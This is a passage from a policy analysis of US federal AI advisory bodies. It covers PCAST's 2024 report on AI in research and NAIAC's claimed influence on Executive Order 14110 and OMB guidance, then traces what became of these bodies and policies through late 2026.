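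PCAST made these judgments in April 2024, when it thought fully replacing people in most work was far off. Two years later, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote that AI had quickly gone from a novelty to a vital resource and, in some cases, "a present existential threat". The organizers of the Harvard CMSA summit reported in *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) that AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics by late 2026, and that 32 mathematicians met at the summit that October to discuss how their field should evaluate, produce and publish research.

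### The five recommendations

PCAST's most concrete request was money for the NAIRR, the shared research resource. A two-year pilot had started in January 2024 with donated resources, and Congress had appropriated no funds for it. PCAST wanted the government to expand it quickly to the size the NAIRR task force had planned, and to use it to develop smaller models that researchers could run cheaply. PCAST argued that companies owned the most powerful models and often gave access only to selected researchers, so others could not check the results. It also feared an "AI monoculture", in which scientists depended on a few suppliers and neglected other approaches.

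Dally told the meeting that the United States risked losing its lead through underinvestment, and pointed to India's plan to spend $1.2 billion on AI infrastructure. A fully funded NAIRR would probably have bought chips or computing time from companies like his, though the argument against depending on a few companies did little to serve those companies' interests. Andrea Goldsmith, then dean of engineering at Princeton, said that writing proposals for computing time is itself a burden and could shut out the researchers the NAIRR was meant to help. Tao suggested that the NAIRR could eventually offer ready-trained scientific models, which need far less computing to use.

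The second recommendation was to give approved researchers more access to federal data. PCAST wanted the government to:

- expand two existing programmes for secure access, the National Secure Data Service Demonstration and the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers;
- update its database guidelines as privacy techniques improve, for instance by adding controlled random noise or using artificial records that resemble the real ones;
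- enforce rules that require federally funded researchers to share their data, and extend them to AI models trained on it;
- use AI, in the long run, to clean and organise federal data sets.

PCAST conceded that no technique could guarantee absolute privacy.

It also recommended more joint research by universities, companies and government laboratories. Funding agencies might have to change how they work with industry and whom they can support. Partners should agree on intellectual property and licensing at the outset, and make sure a company's commercial incentives fit the project's public purpose. The report suggested joint work on public scientific databases and on large models that combine several kinds of data.

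The fourth recommendation, on responsible use, was the one most likely to change a scientist's daily work. The report asked agencies to "consider" changing their guidelines to require a plan from researchers applying for federal money. The plan would assess risks such as bias, privacy leaks and results that others could not reproduce, and explain who would supervise any automated process. To limit the paperwork, agencies would supply model procedures. NSF and NIST would continue to fund research on benchmarks for accuracy and fairness, and on tools for telling artificial data from real data. At the meeting, Greene went further than the final text and said that agencies should require the plans.

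Finally, PCAST wanted agencies to experiment with how scientists and AI work together, with the aim of producing good science rather than automating as much as possible. Agencies could offer more flexible funding, try new measures of success, and study which combinations of people and machines work well. Universities and journals might give more credit for building good data sets, which traditional measures of productivity tend to undervalue.

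Most of this built on existing programmes. PCAST addressed its report to the President, but the expensive part, the NAIRR, depended on Congress. FACA gives the President or a delegate one year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about such a report, or why he will not act. For *Supercharging Research*, that year ended in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

### Errors, bias and misuse

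PCAST acknowledged that AI models could state falsehoods convincingly, repeat biases in their training data and use a great deal of energy. If researchers released artificial data without labelling it, others might mistake it for real observations and build on it. AI that designs proteins could also help someone create a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen, by accident or on purpose, so PCAST called for screening, monitoring and a prompt response. The executive summary lists malicious use among the risks, but not loss of control over AI, which partly answers the question on LessWrong.

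Its main remedy was to check AI's output by other means, such as laboratory experiments, clinical trials or conventional simulations. Researchers are already expected to verify and repeat each other's work, so PCAST considered science a good place to try out AI. Frances Arnold, a co-chair of the council, remarked that users still need to question a model and understand what it is doing. Tao responded by citing software that checks mathematical proofs. Arnold then asked how verification would work in materials science. Greene answered that people must be involved at every step, and Tao added that laboratory experiments are the final test.

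This remedy works best where a decisive test exists, and is weaker in social science and policy, where PCAST also hoped for large gains but clean experiments are often impossible. Levin mentioned facial recognition, which may work better for some populations than others depending on its training data. Press was less concerned. He had asked a language model to write code for analysing census data, then asked how to check the results for bias, and it wrote code for that too. Press thought such tools could check themselves without a human's pride of ownership. But a model checking its own work may make the same mistake twice, so this is not the outside check that the report calls for.

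Perlmutter worried that AI could leave users "armed but dangerous", able to produce something that looked like real analysis but answered the wrong question. Graduate students take years to learn to avoid such mistakes, and he described new courses that let students make them with AI and then see what went wrong. Dennis Assanis, president of the University of Delaware, added that problems of attribution and research integrity extended well beyond science, so agencies that fund the humanities, libraries and museums needed guidance too.

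### PCAST's other advice on AI

*Supercharging Research* was the AI group's only report and the only one of PCAST's listed releases from the period with AI in its title. In earlier reports, PCAST had asked for better access to satellite data for predicting wildfires, disaster records for estimating storm damage, and health data for improving patient safety. The AI group used all three as examples in its case for opening federal data. A separate group on social science, which Levin described at the April meeting, was looking at how AI could measure the effects of federal programmes on small populations.

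After its last meeting on January 10, 2025, the full council sent Biden a closing letter, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (PCAST, 2025). It contains little new advice on AI. Members praised the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Executive Order 14110, suggested combining AI with automated laboratories to speed up discovery, and called nuclear power essential for meeting AI's growing demand for electricity. Their main concern was research funding in general. Congress had not supported Biden's recent budget requests for it, and they warned that companies' own research could not thrive unless public investment kept pace.

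## Which advice became policy, and what survived after January 2025

In May 2024, seven months after Executive Order 14110, NAIAC published a one-page sheet on its impact. The committee wrote that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations" and listed eight examples, including Chief AI Officers and immigration rules for AI experts.

Some of the sheet's examples are weaker than others. The one about partnerships to build foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) for science, energy and national security repeats the order almost word for word and matches none of the 24 actions in the committee's Year 1 report. The immigration example also borrows the order's wording. Whoever compiled the sheet seems to have started from the order and worked back to the committee's advice.

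Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, so only advice published before then could have shaped it. The Year 1 report had been out for more than five months, long enough for officials to use it. But a list of documents saved from the website of NAIAC (2025) shows only one other recommendation before October, a memo on emerging economies. Five more came out in October, when the order must have been nearly finished. Later recommendations could at most have influenced the guidance on agencies' own use of AI that OMB issued on March 28, 2024.

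The table compares six of the committee's requests with what the order or OMB did.

| NAIAC's request | What followed | Match | Earlier sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Chief Responsible AI Officer for the government | A Chief AI Officer in each agency | Weak | Some agencies already had Chief AI Officers |
| Emerging Technology Council, perhaps led by the Vice President | White House AI Council, led by a deputy chief of staff | Partial | National Security Commission on AI, 2021; bills in Congress |
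| Trial of the AI Risk Management Framework in three agencies | Binding rules for nearly all agencies, based partly on the framework | Same aim, different method | Congress, in a 2020 law requiring OMB guidance |
| Build the NAIRR | A pilot | Close, but small | NAIRR task force, January 2023 |
| Easier immigration and more federal hiring of AI experts | Visa changes within existing law, and a hiring drive | Fairly close | National Security Commission on AI, 2021 |
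| Narrower exemptions from agencies' lists of AI uses | More detailed lists, and totals for the uses left out | Partial | Government Accountability Office, 2023, on gaps in the lists |

### Posts and councils

Biden never created a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Instead, the order had the director of OMB convene and chair a council of the agencies' AI leaders. OMB was one of the two places the committee had suggested for coordination, and the one with real power over agencies, but AI is a small part of its director's already large job.

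The Chief AI Officers match a different proposal, that every agency should have a senior official in charge of AI. JD Supra's *How can the US do better with AI*, a summary of the Year 1 report, gives "Chief AI Officer" as an example of such a post. Biden's order and the OMB guidance made the post mandatory. OMB gave agencies 60 days to fill it and let them add the duties to those of an existing technology chief, as the committee had suggested. The match is close, but the idea was not new. President Trump's order of December 2020 had already told agencies to specify who would coordinate their work under the order, and the health department had a Chief AI Officer in 2021. Axios (2024) reported that Eric Hysen, the chief information officer at Homeland Security, took on the second title in September 2023, a month before Biden's order.

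The White House AI Council resembled the proposed Emerging Technology Council in its membership. NAIAC (2023) had suggested ten cabinet secretaries, and the order included all ten of their departments. But the Vice President was not a member, though the Vice President's chief of staff was, and the deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council. The council also dealt only with AI, whereas the committee wanted a body for emerging technology in general.

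The proposal had circulated in Washington for two years before NAIAC took it up, as a footnote in the Year 1 report shows. The footnote cites the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which proposed a technology council chaired by the Vice President. It also cites a failed Senate amendment from May 2021, a House measure from June 2022 that also failed, and a paper by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that carried on the commission's work. Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the commission's staff and then the think tank, sat on NAIAC.

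### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

The committee proposed a cautious trial of the AI Risk Management Framework, in which three agencies would use it and report back within a year. OMB skipped the trial and issued guidance that set minimum practices for any AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as testing a system under realistic conditions, assessing its likely impact and monitoring it in use. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply, stop using the system, or obtain an extension or waiver.

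The order derived these practices from both NIST's framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. OMB only encouraged agencies to use the rest of the framework, so the impact sheet's phrase "Adopting the NIST AI Risk Management Framework across federal agencies" overstates what happened. However, OMB's rules went well beyond the committee's advice in that they were binding and covered far more than three agencies. They were arguably closer to what the four dissenters had wanted, though they gave individuals no new right to sue.

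OMB would have had to issue some guidance anyway. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to tell agencies how to use AI and reduce the risk of discrimination, and OMB had missed the deadline.

The exemptions from agencies' lists of AI uses are the only case here that came entirely after the order. NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee made its proposal in February 2024, a month before OMB issued the final guidance but three months after it published a draft. The final guidance required agencies to identify which of their listed uses affected rights or safety and to explain how they managed the risks. For uses they could not list individually, agencies still had to publish totals, including how many affected rights or safety.

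That partly addresses the subcommittee's worry about secrecy in law enforcement, because the public would learn how many sensitive uses there were, though not what they were. OMB left the details of the exemption for common commercial products to separate instructions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had reported in December 2023 that most agencies' lists contained gaps or errors, so OMB had reason to act even without NAIAC's advice.

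### Computing, visas and hiring

The order gave NSF 90 days to start a NAIRR pilot, and NSF did so in January 2024, just inside the deadline. This closely matched the committee's advice, but the committee had only asked the government to carry out the NAIRR task force's plan, and the order refers to the task force's recommendations. The pilot was also far smaller than the resource the task force had designed.

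The order directed the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visa processing for AI experts and to clarify the immigration rules for people of extraordinary ability, entrepreneurs and others. The committee had asked for reform in this direction. But the main obstacle was the limits on work visas and green cards, most of which Congress sets and an executive order can't change.

For federal hiring, the order created a task force on AI talent and told agencies to recruit through existing programmes such as the U.S. Digital Service. It did not create the digital service academy the committee had recommended. The committee was again repeating older advice, since the National Security Commission on AI had proposed a similar academy in 2021, along with the easier immigration for technical experts that Biden accepted.

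### What the matches can prove

Two documents can agree because one influenced the other, or because both drew on the same earlier work. Most of these six cases have an obvious earlier source. The committee may also have taken ideas from the government. The Year 1 report acknowledges briefings from the White House and six agencies, and lists Mulligan, Latonero and Commerce Secretary Raimondo among those who helped. Advisers who talk regularly to officials tend to recommend things those officials are already considering.

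The impact sheet also lists only successes. A fair test would include the recommendations for a Chief Responsible AI Officer, the academy and six permanent employees for the Initiative Office. The committee was still asking for a fully staffed office in January 2025.

A statement from someone who drafted the order, or a citation in OMB's guidance, would be better evidence if it linked a particular provision to the committee. The public record contains little evidence of this kind. For the NAIRR pilot, the White House credited the order with directing it and said it followed the task force's report, rather than crediting the committee.

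NAIAC may still have had influence. Executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the same report as a union official and civil rights advocates, which may have made its proposals politically safer to adopt. The text of an order would not show that effect. The public evidence supports the phrase "consistent with NAIAC's recommendations", but "operationalized" implies more than anyone has shown.

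### PCAST and the NAIRR pilot

The order commissioned PCAST's report on AI in research. In May 2024, OSTP, NSF and PCAST held an event for the report and the first 35 awards of computing time under the NAIRR pilot. Ten of the researchers who received computing time showed their work. The guests included 26 companies and other organisations from the AI industry, among them NVIDIA, AMD, Microsoft and Google, whose employees had helped write the report.

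The pilot had begun three months before PCAST approved the report, so the event does not show that the report led to the awards. PCAST wanted a much larger NAIRR, which Congress did not provide while Biden was in office.

Several later measures resemble PCAST's advice. The Trump White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, called for a lasting NAIRR and secure access to restricted federal data through NSF and the Department of Energy. NSF then announced an operations centre for the NAIRR. It also put $75 million into open AI models for science, with another $77 million from NVIDIA, and offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers can run remotely with AI. These figures come from the House Science Committee.

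PCAST had recommended shared scientific models and partnerships of this sort in 2024, and its closing letter had suggested combining AI with automated laboratories. But others had made similar proposals. The House committee approved a bill to establish the NAIRR in 2024, and a bipartisan House task force recommended more computing power for researchers that December. The most likely explanation is that many people working on science policy wanted the same things.

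### What lasted after the change of administration

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council. OMB's guidance, a separate document, stayed in force for the time being. On January 23 Trump signed a new order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that called for an AI action plan within 180 days. It assigned the plan to the President's science, AI and national security advisers, in coordination with other officials, and did not assign NAIAC a role.

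Five days later, on January 28, the committee approved a draft with ten priorities for Trump. Vogel commended the new administration for its early attention to AI and called the document the start of a dialogue, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. The priorities were:

1. the workforce;
2. public understanding of AI;
3. education;
4. science;
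5. health;
6. government;
7. small businesses, entrepreneurs and nonprofits;
8. AI governance;
9. AI for the American people, meaning projects that companies have little commercial reason to pursue;
10. law enforcement.

Much of the content repeated NAIAC's earlier calls for a fully staffed Initiative Office, wider international use of the AI Risk Management Framework and more money for the AI Safety Institute, whose budget was about $10 million. The newer ideas included a national campaign on AI literacy, a shared system for testing the AI models that agencies buy, and a White House task force on AI-assisted scams, stalking and blackmail.

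The committee tried hard to present its draft as a continuation of Trump's own policy, citing his 2019 and 2020 orders in footnotes. It went too far when it wrote that Trump signed the Initiative Act in December 2019. The Act was part of the defence bill that he vetoed in December 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. One proposal was also nearly useless by the time of the vote, because it concerned an announcement at the Paris AI summit less than two weeks later.

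OMB replaced its guidance in April 2025 but kept much of the structure. Agencies still need a Chief AI Officer and must publish lists of their AI uses. OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept requirements for testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. It dropped the separate duty to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The director of OMB also had to set up a new council of Chief AI Officers, which will end after five years unless OMB extends it.

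By October 2026 the officer posts still existed, but many had no known or permanent holder. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* covers 25 agencies. It lists the officer as unknown at six, including the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Energy Department, and as acting at seven others. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in September 2026. Some officers have changed their titles accordingly.) Agencies can meet the requirement to appoint an officer without giving that person much power.

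The Action Plan treated the committee's other causes unevenly. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It also supported recruiting leading AI researchers into government and recommended that NIST strengthen the government's response to AI incidents, a subject on which the committee had made proposals in November 2023 and January 2025. Immigration policy moved away from the committee's position in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad.

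The AI Safety Institute survived under other names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on testing models, national security risks and voluntary agreements with companies. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. The committee had wanted the institute inside NIST, an agency that values its distance from politics.

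### The three bodies in late 2026

NAIAC still exists in law but appears to be dormant. NIST's *Request for Nominations for Members* (2025) invited nominations in April 2025, around the time the original members' three-year terms were running out. A later call from NIST added that members might advise on topics in the AI Action Plan. NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated on July 22, 2026, lists no scheduled meetings and gives an email address for requesting a list of current members. There is no clear public sign that the committee has met since January 2025. The four people appointed in 2024 may still have time left in their terms, but it is unclear whether the committee has enough members to function.

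The administration ended more than 100 advisory panels in 2025, according to *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American. Others, like NAIAC, still officially existed, but agencies stopped convening them, including one at the National Institutes of Health that Congress had required. A White House spokesman defended the cuts as removing "bureaucratic bloat". Because Congress exempted NAIAC from the usual two-year limit, the administration cannot let it expire, but the President loses little by leaving it idle.

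It is less clear whether the Initiative Office survived. Congress has not repealed the section of the Initiative Act that requires it, but no director seems to have been named since Kornbluh left in January 2025. In autumn 2026 the website menu of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) listed PCAST and the interagency science council but not the Initiative Office. That omission is weak evidence, and staff elsewhere in OSTP may be doing the office's work. OSTP led the Action Plan and oversees its implementation, so federal AI policy is still being coordinated, though the Initiative Office, which Congress created for that job, has no visible role.

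In Trump's second term, Lynne Parker, the founding director of the National AI Initiative Office, was counselor to OSTP's director and executive director of PCAST. FedScoop called her OSTP's second-in-command. She might have seemed the natural person to revive the initiative office, but she announced her departure on August 12, 2025, less than three weeks after the Action Plan came out and seven months before PCAST had any members.

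PCAST is the only one of the three bodies that is clearly active. Trump re-established it in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177, which is cited on the council's page, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2026). The White House announced the first 13 members only on March 25, 2026, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The co-chairs are David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP.

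Almost all the members of Trump's new council are current or former chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Earlier councils mixed university researchers with companies' technical leaders, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Eight of the 15 people who served on the council in Trump's first term were university scientists. The new council has one, the physicist John Martinis, though Trump can appoint up to 11 more members. Lisa Su of AMD is the only member kept from Biden's council, where she also served in the AI working group.

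After its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, a White House task force of senior officials agreed to commission a PCAST report on the risks of AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force is a separate source of advice and has 120 days to finish its work. The PCAST report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". Biden's PCAST had left loss of control out of its main list of risks.
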